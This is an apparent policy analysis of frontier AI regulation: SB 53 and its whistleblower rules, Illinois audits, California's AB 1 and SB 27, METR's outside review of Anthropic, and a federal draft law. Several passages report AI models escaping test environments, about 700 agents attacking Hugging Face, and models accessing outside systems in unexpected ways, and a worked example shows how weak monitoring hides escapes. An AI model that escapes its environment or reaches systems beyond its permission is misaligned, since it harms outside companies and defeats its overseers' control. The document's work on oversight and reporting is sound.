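| A model breaks into another company's systems | Not in the Hugging Face case, according to the state | Yes | Yes |
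| A thief copies the weights and nobody is hurt | No | No | Yes |

A broader rule would bring in many minor reports. If developers sent 2,000 a year and an official spent two hours on each, the work would take 4,000 hours, or a little over two full-time jobs, which is affordable. The greater danger is that officials would stop reading carefully if only five of the 2,000 mattered. The rule would also have to define what counts as one incident. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to Mission Local, and a single report would have been more useful than 700 separate ones.

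Arnold and Llerena propose saving urgent reports for the most severe events and letting developers report most others periodically. If a full report would distract engineers from containing the problem, the developer could send a simple notice and add the details later. This seems right for events that stay inside the company. But when a model has entered another company's systems, that company needs an immediate warning, and the state laws do not require the developer to give one.

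Broader reporting could also discourage thorough testing, much as the duty to summarise risk assessments gives companies a reason not to carry them out. Suppose one developer runs 500 demanding tests a year and reports 20 escapes, while a rival runs 50 and reports two. The rival looks ten times safer, although both reported escapes in 4 percent of their tests. If the rival's monitoring also misses half of its escapes, its true rate is 8 percent, twice the rate it reported. A count of incidents therefore means little unless the developer also reports how many tests it ran and how well it monitored them.

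Arnold and Llerena propose minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that a company cannot avoid reporting by testing less. They would also let companies anonymise and combine their reports, so that nobody suffers for finding a problem. It makes sense to keep company names from the public for minor events, but the reports would lose much of their purpose if the regulator could not tell which company had an incident and compare it with that company's plan.

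The benefits of a broader rule seem to outweigh these drawbacks if it excludes behaviour that testers deliberately elicit and that stays inside the test environment. Developers could report escapes and thefts of weights within 72 hours, and report other safety failures quarterly, along with the number of tests they ran. In each report, they should identify the part of the plan that was supposed to prevent the event and state whether staff had followed it.

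## Who can check that a developer followed its plan?

A developer's own employees are often the only people who can tell whether it followed its safety plan. No state law now in force gives outsiders a routine right to inspect a developer's records. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028, and a California bill of December 2026 would place evaluators chosen by the state inside the largest companies. Until one of these takes effect, outside checks depend on what a company agrees to show, staff willing to speak, or an investigation by an attorney general.

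### What each checker can see

The fictional company from the first section promised that an outside team would attack its filters for 200 hours before release. Only people in certain positions could find out whether the team did this.

| Checker | What they can see | Could they confirm the 200 hours? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside readers | The published plan, the report on each model, and how the model behaves after release | Only by trusting the company's account |
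| Employees | Internal records and conversations, mostly about their own work | Yes, if they worked on the test |
| Independent evaluators | Whatever the company agrees to show them | Only if the company shares the logs |
| Auditors in Illinois, from 2028 | Unredacted copies of the published documents, and the company's internal controls | They should be able to |
| State officials | Confidential summaries and incident reports | Probably not without a subpoena |

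Outside readers are best able to check a company when its public statements conflict. The Midas Project built its accusation against OpenAI by comparing a system card with a safety plan. But readers cannot discover a skipped test if the company never mentions it. Employees know far more, though each usually knows only a part. The engineer who hired the outside team may not know what the chief risk officer read before signing.

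### Following a plan and having a good one

To audit compliance, an auditor compares logs, dates and signatures with the plan to establish whether the company did what it promised. Assessing the plan's adequacy, meaning whether following it makes the model safe enough, takes expert judgement about threats, and experts may disagree.

Suppose an auditor confirms that the outside team attacked the filters for 200 hours and failed to break them, and that the chief risk officer then signed. A security specialist who reads the same file notices that the team consisted of two people who had never attacked a language model before. The company complied with its plan, but its test is weak evidence that the filters work.

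Companies that promise almost nothing can also pass a compliance audit most easily. Since most published plans are vague, auditors could find full compliance at companies whose safeguards are poor. Auditors could address this by listing every commitment too vague to test, so that readers would give less weight to a clean result based on such commitments.

A narrower question, between these two kinds of check, is whether a company's evidence supports what it says about its own risks. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, has examined this in more depth than any other outside group whose work is public.

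### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR began with a pilot in February and March 2026. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four developers took part: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. Each let METR use the strongest models it had in-house and read the raw text those models produce while reasoning.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger of AI automating AI research. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey on the use of its model, which METR thought was weak evidence because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR had also found in earlier research that people's answers to such surveys are poorly calibrated.

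The next assessment went much deeper. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic also let them read the private version of its August risk report.

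METR estimated that the abilities of Anthropic's models on well-specified tasks were growing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Its main measurement was an index combining many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

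Even with this much access, the evaluators could not narrow the answer much. An official with only a short summary from the company would be in a far worse position.

Readers of the public version saw less of the evidence than METR did. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

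That reason is plausible, because a method that speeds up research at one company would probably speed it up at others. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered. The redactions are more serious because METR found that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

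METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and to say whether a finding depended significantly on the missing material. It used these rights to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know how much the conclusions depend on trusting METR.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out alongside the assessment and covers the August report. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought these models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

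*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public report with the private version. Anthropic said publicly that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Its central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

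Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its central estimate, so it would be hard to call it false. But it left out the doubt that mattered most to anyone wondering whether the company was near its threshold. Nobody could have noticed the omission without the private text, which makes this the best evidence so far that giving outsiders access reveals things that publication does not.

Five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in its securities disclosure that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The timing does not prove that METR prompted the disclosure.

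METR's assessment covered one risk among several and did not establish whether Anthropic had followed every step of its plan. It also happened because Anthropic agreed to it, and Anthropic or another developer could refuse a future assessment.

### Audit rules from SB 1047 to Illinois

Legislators have tried several times to require outside checks. California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have required annual independent audits from January 2026. According to the Legislature's summary of the bill, the Attorney General could have obtained the unredacted audit report on request.

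A draft of SB 53 would have required audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before the final votes. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that they weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. The audit requirement would not have helped anyone check a plan in 2026, but it would have given accounting firms and research groups a date to prepare for, and so a reason to train people.

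Illinois has set an earlier date, requiring each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result.

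The auditor must say whether the developer has "substantially" complied with the act's framework requirements, explain each material deviation and recommend improvements. The report must also cover the company's internal controls, the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor signs it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. A developer that does not have the audit done faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

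"Substantially" will need interpretation. If the invented company promised 200 hours of work by an outside team and the team worked 195, an auditor would probably call that substantial compliance, but it would be hard to say the same of 120 hours. The duty to explain deviations helps because a careful auditor could record the missing hours even while passing the company overall.

Audits under the act check only whether a company followed its plan, so a company with a weak plan can pass. Officials also see only the redacted report. Illinois could follow METR's agreement with Anthropic and let each auditor state publicly whether a conclusion depends on material the company redacted.

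### California's AB 1

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, introduced AB 1 on 7 December 2026 to strengthen SB 53. Her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) describes the bill's central proposal as independent oversight by "state-assigned embedded evaluators", who would work inside large frontier developers. The United States already does something similar in nuclear power, where the federal regulator stations resident inspectors at each plant.

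An embedded evaluator could see a problem while the company still had time to fix it. An annual auditor who arrives in March might learn that the company skipped a test before releasing a model the previous May. By then, customers would have been using the model for ten months. An evaluator on site in May could have asked about the missing test before the release.

The bill also changes who counts as a large developer. It replaces SB 53's revenue test with a threshold of $100 million a year in spending on frontier AI research and development, so a company that spends more than that would count even if it had no customers.

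Several other provisions would fill gaps in SB 53:

- Developers would have to assess each frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally as well as before release.
- The definition of a critical safety incident would expand to cover events like the attack on Hugging Face. The deadline for reporting would fall from 15 days to 24 hours, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk.
- The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or to disclose information about one.

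According to Mowshowitz, AB 1 would also treat AI systems that improve themselves as a source of catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz supports the bill but expects legislators to fix technical problems in the text. California's Department of Justice, Attorney General Rob Bonta and the advocacy group Encode are co-sponsors. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the bill personally, not on behalf of their employers.

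Inspectors embedded with a developer's engineers for years may come to see problems as the engineers do, or hope for a job with them. For this reason, American nuclear regulators limit how long an inspector can stay at one site, and California could do the same.

### The White House accord

Federal policy has so far relied on voluntary promises. In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what they then agreed.

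| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Say publicly how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of its board review whether it is complying |

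These auditors could start work a year before those in Illinois. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, which carries a Reuters report, the controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways." This is a real problem, since OpenAI's models accessed systems in unexpected ways in July.

But the companies must hire auditors a month before there are minimum standards for the audits. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the five deadlines requires a company to publish its auditor's findings, and a company that misses a deadline breaks no law. The accord could still matter if it creates a group of working auditors before 2028 or if the government makes it binding. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering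 the second option.

### Who pays the auditor

A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one. Illinois bans payment that depends on the audit's result, but an auditor who wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to please the company.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a way to make auditors more independent of the companies they check. Factories there used to hire the auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For two years, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues instead assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) found that these auditors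 reported much more truthfully and that the factories they audited then cut pollution.

Emissions are easier to remeasure than the quality of a safety test is to recheck, so the result may not fully apply to AI. It still supports having the state assign evaluators, as AB 1 would, rather than letting developers choose them.

METR is funded by donations rather than by fees from the companies it evaluates. It took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, though it accepted free use of the company's models. But it still needs a company's permission to evaluate it. An evaluator that criticises a company harshly may not be invited back, and only a legal right of access would change that.

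### Whether enough people can do the work

Illinois requires auditors to have demonstrated competence in frontier model safety and to follow generally accepted auditing standards. Nobody has yet settled on such standards for frontier AI, though financial auditors have had them for decades. News From The States' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that legislators are still learning about the evaluators' job and its pitfalls. The European Code of Practice allows for a shortage of evaluators by letting a signatory go without independent outside testing if it searched early and found nobody qualified.

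METR's work gives a rough idea of how many people are needed to check developers. Examining one kind of risk at one company took two and a half people eleven weeks, or 27.5 person-weeks. Examining five kinds of risk at five companies every year would take 25 times as much, or about 690 person-weeks. That is 15 people working 46 weeks a year. If each cost $500,000 a year, the total would be $7.5 million, or $1.5 million per company. That is 0.3 percent of revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that the state laws call large.

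Cost is therefore not a good reason to do without audits. It is harder to find fifteen specialists who neither work for a developer nor expect to. The Carnegie Endowment's report on carrying out SB 53 shows how small the field is. By the time Ziosi and colleagues published it in November 2026, one member of the writing group had moved to Anthropic, an adviser had moved to OpenAI, and another writer had joined California's Office of Emergency Services. Such moves are normal in a young field and imply nothing improper. But an audit law that barred everyone with past ties to a developer would exclude many of the people who could do the work, so it makes more sense to require disclosure and a waiting period.

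Legislators can also help create the auditing profession. AB 1405, another of Bauer-Kahan's bills, would require auditors to enrol with a state agency and meet minimum standards, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026) reports that in June 2026 she and Senator Jerry McNerney announced they were amending AB 1405 to work with SB 813, his bill on third-party assessments.

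### Whether access creates a security risk

Each additional person who learns a company's secrets might leak them or be recruited by a foreign intelligence service. The risk depends on what the checker needs to see. To confirm that testers spent 200 hours attacking a model, an auditor needs logs and a few interviews, but not the model's weights. In Illinois, the company can insist that the auditor read the documents on its premises.

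An evaluator who judges adequacy needs access to more sensitive material. METR (2026) says it limits exposure by sorting information into six levels of confidentiality and sharing facts about unreleased models only with the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codename.

How much outside evaluators add to the risk of a leak depends on how many people already know the secret. Giving ten evaluators access increases that number by 0.2 percent if 5,000 employees can already see a document, but by 20 percent if only 50 employees know a research method. Developers have a fair case for keeping evaluators away from the most closely held methods when a less sensitive measurement would answer the question, but a much weaker case for withholding the record of whether a promised test took place.

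### Employees who report problems

An employee can see a breach of the plan years before any auditor arrives. SB 53 bars developers from punishing "covered employees" who report a breach, and from using contracts to stop them from reporting. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

A covered employee may report a developer if they have reasonable cause to believe that its activities create a catastrophic risk that puts the public in "specific and substantial danger", or that it has violated SB 53. The employee may tell the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. SB 53 does not list journalists or outside evaluators as recipients of these reports.

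Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly updates to officers and directors. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Illinois has adopted most of the same protections.

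The California Governor's Office (2025) said the law "protects whistleblowers who disclose significant health and safety risks". Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports critics' complaint that the law promises more than it delivers because late amendments narrowed who is eligible for protection and weakened the safeguards they had sought.

SB 53's wording partly supports them. In the 200-hour example, the outside team's own members are the most likely to know that it stopped after 120 hours, but they are contractors, and SB 53 protects only employees. SB 1047 would have also covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. A product engineer who overheard that the team had stopped early might also fall outside SB 53's definition, because assessing risk is not that engineer's job.

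An older California law reduces the gap by protecting any employee who tells the government about a suspected violation of state law. SB 53 made it a violation for a large developer to break its own plan, so the engineer could probably report the missing hours safely. The narrow definition matters more when a danger involves no violation, for instance if a company fully follows a weak plan and an employee outside the safety team sees that it is not working.

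### The OpenAI dismissals

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts that month in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

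The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was how it was done. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public evidence does not show who is right. A company can have good reasons to punish a careless disclosure, even one made to a trusted evaluator, but it can also use a confidentiality rule as a pretext. To judge this case, someone would need to see what the researchers shared, what their instructions allowed and how OpenAI had treated similar conduct before.

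According to Korbak, SB 53 might offer little protection to staff who talk to METR, since METR is neither a government authority nor part of the company. That is a weakness in a system that relies on outside evaluators. METR's assessment of Anthropic drew on about fifteen interviews with staff, and people who fear for their jobs will say less. Developers and evaluators could reduce this risk by agreeing in writing, before an assessment starts, what staff may discuss. Legislators could also add evaluators working under such an agreement to the law's list of recipients for protected disclosures.

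### The state offices that receive the reports

In California, incident reports and summaries of internal risk go to the Office of Emergency Services, whose main experience is with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. Illinois also chose its emergency management agency, together with the Attorney General. New York put its new office in the Department of Financial Services, which has long supervised banks and insurers and is used to questioning reluctant companies.

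New York and Illinois charge large developers a share of the cost of running their programmes, which gives their offices money for specialists. SB 53 includes no such fee, so California's office depends on the ordinary state budget. The office has started to hire from the field, including one of the Carnegie writers, but one appointment is little evidence of its capacity. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating AI. AB 1 would create a California Frontier AI Preparedness Center, according to Mowshowitz.

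If five large developers each send a summary every quarter, the office receives 20 a year. At two weeks for each, one specialist could read them all. The hard part is recognising when a test was too weak or a number leaves out something important, as METR did with "not yet by a factor of 2".

Governments can get some of this expertise from outside groups. METR belongs to California's Cybersecurity Task Force and gives technical help to the European AI Office. But METR could criticise Anthropic's wording because it had the private report and eleven weeks of access. SB 53's reporting rules don't give California's office comparable access, and hiring better staff would not change that.

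## Is disclosure enough, or should law also set safety standards?

California, New York and Illinois require large developers to publish a safety plan and follow it, but none of them sets a level of safety the plan must reach. A law that did might forbid a company to release a model until an outside team had tried for 200 hours to get past its filters and failed. The original RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in 2025, had a looser standard. It would have barred releases that posed certain risks, as the Carnegie Endowment noted that July. The 2026 rewrite, which follows California's text, has no such ban.

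Some people want the law to require only disclosure, while others see disclosure as a way to gather evidence for later rules. A third group wants minimum standards for safety plans now, and a fourth wants government to limit how fast companies develop AI.

### Disclosure alone

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who now works at OpenAI, has argued that SB 53 may be stronger because it doesn't prescribe technical standards. In Gallagher's summary, Ball thinks the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so technologists should lead. John Bailey takes a similar view in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for such a technology.

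SB 53 gives some support to the case against setting safety standards in law. Its main technical number, the threshold of 10^26 operations, becomes a worse guide to a model's abilities as algorithms improve. A statute that also fixed tests and pass marks would contain dozens of numbers that became outdated in the same way. The Reason Foundation also argues that disclosure lets legislators build rules around demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones.

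Howell (2026) argues in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* that managing risk in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing it in frontier models. This is a good reason for bank and hospital regulators to act as well. But no bank or hospital regulator would have been watching the internal test during which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face.

Ball's argument is mostly about methods, but a law can specify how safe the result has to be and still let a company choose its methods. SB 53 leaves both to the company. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, likes the law's light touch but concedes that a developer can comply by publishing a document that has no meaningful content. Bullock's example is xAI, whose "barebones" plan describes its practices in general terms. California has no realistic way to demand the level of detail that xAI's competitors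 typically provide.

The Reason Foundation also worries that the required filings could become a formality, and expects legislators to consider stricter measures if that happens. This suggests that the law can fairly be judged by whether the filings help officials respond to risks. California has little evidence so far that they do, since officials decided that the best-known incident of 2026 did not have to be reported.

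### Disclosure as a first step

Ziosi and colleagues defend SB 53 as "a critical first step" that should not be the last. Disclosure produces evidence that legislators can use to write better rules. It also gives officials practice in securely collecting, analysing and sharing information about frontier AI, which is one reason *Radical Optionality* recommends reporting requirements. Bullock similarly argues that the federal government should start building expertise now, because officials will need it if AI becomes a serious threat to national security within a few years, and they cannot build it in days or even months.

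Nobody has specified how much evidence would be enough to justify setting safety standards. A California department recommends changes to SB 53's definitions every year, but no finding, however alarming, obliges the legislature to act. Legislators can always wait for another year of reports, and waiting is riskier when AI improves faster. If METR is right that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, they now improve about as much in two years as they used to in four.

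Evidence of the attack on Hugging Face has already led to one proposal for stronger rules, AB 1, which would make such events reportable. But legislators learned of the attack from the companies' announcements, not from a report under SB 53. Disclosure laws can inform later rules only if they cover the events legislators most need to know about.

### Why a binding plan may promise less

Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, argues that companies that write their own rules will converge on the weakest ones. She thinks an auditor who checked Anthropic against the separate document it wrote for SB 53 would probably pass the company because Anthropic designed the document to be easy to pass. Her argument applies to any law of this kind, because developers who have to do what they write have a reason to write less.

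Suppose the invented company from the first section is choosing between two sentences for its plan:

- "An outside team will attack our filters for 200 hours before each release."
- "We will test our filters appropriately before each release."

The company intends to do the 200 hours whichever promise it makes. It expects the specific promise to bring in an extra $1 million of profit a year from customers who value it. But it sees a 10 percent chance each year that it will fall short, perhaps because the outside team quits halfway. Breaking the specific promise would then cost it $20 million in fines, legal fees and lost business. If it had promised only to act "appropriately", falling short would cost it nothing, because nobody could prove it had broken the promise.

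| Yearly effect on profit | Specific promise | Vague promise |
|---|---|---|
| Extra business | +$1 million | $0 |
| Expected cost of falling short | −$2 million (10% × $20 million) | $0 |
| Total | −$1 million | $0 |

The company therefore publishes the vague sentence, even though it is honest and plans to do all the testing.

Heavier penalties make the vague sentence more attractive. If a breach cost $100 million, the specific promise would lose the company $9 million a year on average, and the vague one would still lose nothing. The penalty is meant to make the company try harder to keep its promise, but the specific promise would pay for itself only if the company cut its chance of falling short to below 1 percent. Raising SB 53's fines without changing anything else could therefore lead companies to follow their plans more carefully but promise less in them.

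The evidence on how companies respond is mixed. Anthropic's compliance document and xAI's plan both fit the prediction, but the Future of Life Institute found that the leading companies published fuller plans as legal deadlines approached. Customers, employees and European regulators may value detail more than the example assumes. If the specific promise brought in $3 million a year instead of $1 million, the company would gain by making it.

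### Possible remedies

A legislature could require plans to include specific details, such as the number of hours outsiders will spend attacking the filters. That would rule out vague promises, but a company could then promise only 20 hours, a target it would almost never miss. Requiring these details makes a plan easier to check, but it does not make the promise stronger unless the law also sets a minimum number.

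A rule against weakening commitments would protect promises that companies have already made, but it would also make every new promise more expensive. In the example, a specific promise costs the company $1 million on average if it can drop the promise after a year, and $10 million if it must keep it for ten years. The company would therefore promise less from the start. It might also keep using an obsolete test because replacing it could look like weakening the plan.

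A notice period would do less harm. If a company had to publish a weaker commitment 90 days before it took effect, the company could still correct a mistake but could not cut its testing the week before a release.

Standards written by people outside the company change its incentives most, because they take the choice away from it. If every large developer has to complete 200 hours, a company gains nothing by leaving the number out of its plan, and its rivals face the same requirement. Gallagher thinks Anthropic's old commitment to pause failed because it applied only to Anthropic. Companies would still have a reason to lobby for a standard of 50 hours, so it matters a lot who writes it.

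A legislature could also set lower penalties for breaking promises that go beyond the legal minimum. If the penalty were only $5 million when the company reported the lapse itself, the expected cost would fall to $500,000 a year, and the company would gain by making the promise. Strict minimum standards, with lower penalties for breaking voluntary promises, seem better than a single penalty for every broken promise.

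### Who could write the standards

Gallagher agrees with Ball that policymakers probably should not write technical standards themselves. She points to accounting in the United States, where a private nonprofit, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the rules for company accounts and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees the board. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, want civil society and the people AI affects to have a voice in the rules too.

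Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets." As Gallagher describes the idea, the government defines the outcome it wants, and licenses and oversees private bodies that compete to develop ways of achieving it.

For example, the government might require a model's filters to stop skilled attackers in more than 99 percent of attempts. One licensed private body might have developers monitor every conversation, while another might have them restrict who can use the model. Developers would prefer whichever method cost them less, so the private bodies would have a reason to find cheaper ways to meet the requirement. They could also replace a failed method without waiting for a legislature to act, which largely answers Ball's objection.

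But developers may choose the most lenient private body instead of the most efficient one. Bullock predicts a similar race to the bottom among auditors in Illinois, because the companies they examine will pay them. To stop this, the government has to notice when a body is too lenient and withdraw its licence.

A government that waited for catastrophes would rarely learn in time that a body's rules were too lenient. Suppose the rules leave each developer with a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year. If five developers followed them for ten years, there would be a 61 percent chance of no catastrophe (0.99^50), so the lenient body would probably look as good as a strict one. The government would have to judge the body by more frequent events, such as successful attacks on filters or escapes from test environments.

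*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) proposes a variant that limits the developers' influence. Safety plans would have to meet federal standards. Developers would choose accredited private verifiers, but the government would assign audits. The verifiers' findings would inform the next set of standards.

Another option is a single private regulator. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reported in July 2026 that the industry and the administration could soon agree on one modelled on FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers. With only one regulator, developers couldn't choose a more lenient one, but there would also be no competing regulators whose results could reveal that its methods were poor. So far, the White House and leading companies have agreed only on voluntary commitments, which Londono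 (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, describes as a path toward self-regulation.

### Limiting the pace of development

Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, introduced in California on 7 December 2026, would limit how the largest developers use their computing power, whatever they promise in their safety plans. Lifland and colleagues, who support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, describe two limits that would start on 1 April 2027.

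One provision of the bill would cap the share of its computing that a developer may use for frontier AI research and development, including training. The bill does not yet specify the percentage. If the cap were 40 percent, a company using 80,000 of its 100,000 chips for this work would have to cut that to 40,000. But if it bought another 100,000 chips, it could use 80,000 again, because the provision limits the share of chips rather than the number. Mowshowitz reports that even someone who supports other parts of the bill has doubts about proportional caps.

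The other is a waiting period after a model's weights last changed. During this period, the developer could train the model further, test it, sell it and use it for safety work, but could not use it to automate frontier AI research. With a 90-day wait, researchers would have three months to find flaws in a model finished on 1 May before it could write training code for its successor on 30 July.

From July 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services could also set other limits on the rate of progress, or require that a minimum share of computing go to safety. Developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

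The main argument for the bill is that disclosure works too slowly. Publishing a report and then passing a law takes a year or more. If AI starts automating its own research, legislators could be reading about models that the company has already replaced several times. Lifland and colleagues hope the bill might save a year, though they call that quite optimistic. Mowshowitz also supports the bill, but would not have a year earlier, for fear that the state would apply it badly or too aggressively.

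Any limit on self-improvement needs a workable definition of the term. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline would count. The cap in SB 27 partly avoids this problem by measuring the amount of computing, but the waiting period depends on whether a model's output "materially" improves a training process. Lifland and colleagues admit that this part is somewhat vague. They also note that a start-up could do AI research with a new model during the waiting period, and the results might reach the model's developer.

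Enforcement is a bigger weakness. Independent verification of the computing reports would begin only on 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap starts, and the regulator could not audit them before then. Each developer could also choose how to measure its computing. Until verification begins, the cap would depend on companies' own figures, so it would have the same weakness as the safety plans it is meant to go beyond.

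California also cannot slow developers in other countries. If its limits held back only some companies, a developer with weaker safeguards might take the lead. Howell (2026), in *Should Governments Regulate an AI Model Development Slowdown?*, thinks AI leaders should find solutions themselves instead of passing the problem to politicians. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, tried this in September 2026 by urging companies to slow down, and OpenAI and xAI backed the proposal (White, *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers*). But a company that slows down voluntarily risks being the only one to do so. A law removes that risk among the companies it covers, which is the best reason to prefer one.

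SB 27 may struggle to pass in its present form. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found that the strictest state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. It also found that proposals for a mandatory shutdown capability had lost support. The mood has changed since then. AB 1 would let the state suspend a model's training, use or release. Another part of December's package would impose a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

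### The draft Great American AI Act

Congress could settle many of these questions nationwide. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, but they had not formally introduced it by early December. The draft takes much of its text from the state laws but adds federal standards and licensed assessors. The table draws on Bullock and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

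| | State laws | Federal draft |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of plans | Mostly up to the developer; New York can make some rules | Commerce Department may set a "minimum quality" |
| Independent assessments | Illinois only, every year from 2028 | Within a year of enactment, then every six months |
| What assessors judge | Whether the developer complied | Whether it complied and whether its safeguards are adequate |
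| Who may assess | Auditors without a special licence | Organisations with a federal licence |
| Critical safety incidents | Most categories require actual harm; deception counts | Harm not required; deception not included |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation; $3 million for later ones in New York and Illinois | $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately |

The draft would fix the main weakness of the Illinois audits, which is that a company with a poor plan can pass them. But Bullock warns that it is unclear what happens when an assessor finds a developer's safeguards inadequate. The federal agency could penalise the developer for refusing to hire an assessor or hand over records, but might not be able to make it improve the safeguards.

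The Future of Privacy Forum thinks the draft's penalties may be weaker than the states', because state laws do not clearly cap a continuing violation at $1 million a day. But the draft looks stronger for a single long breach. A company that sold a model for 100 days without a promised test could owe $100 million under the draft if each day counted, while California might treat the whole period as one violation with a $1 million penalty.

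In return, the draft would stop states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models for three years. Development includes training a model, testing it and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. The override would therefore cover most of what SB 53 requires in a safety plan. It would not cover general laws, so California could probably continue its unfair competition case against OpenAI. States could still regulate what happens after a model's release.

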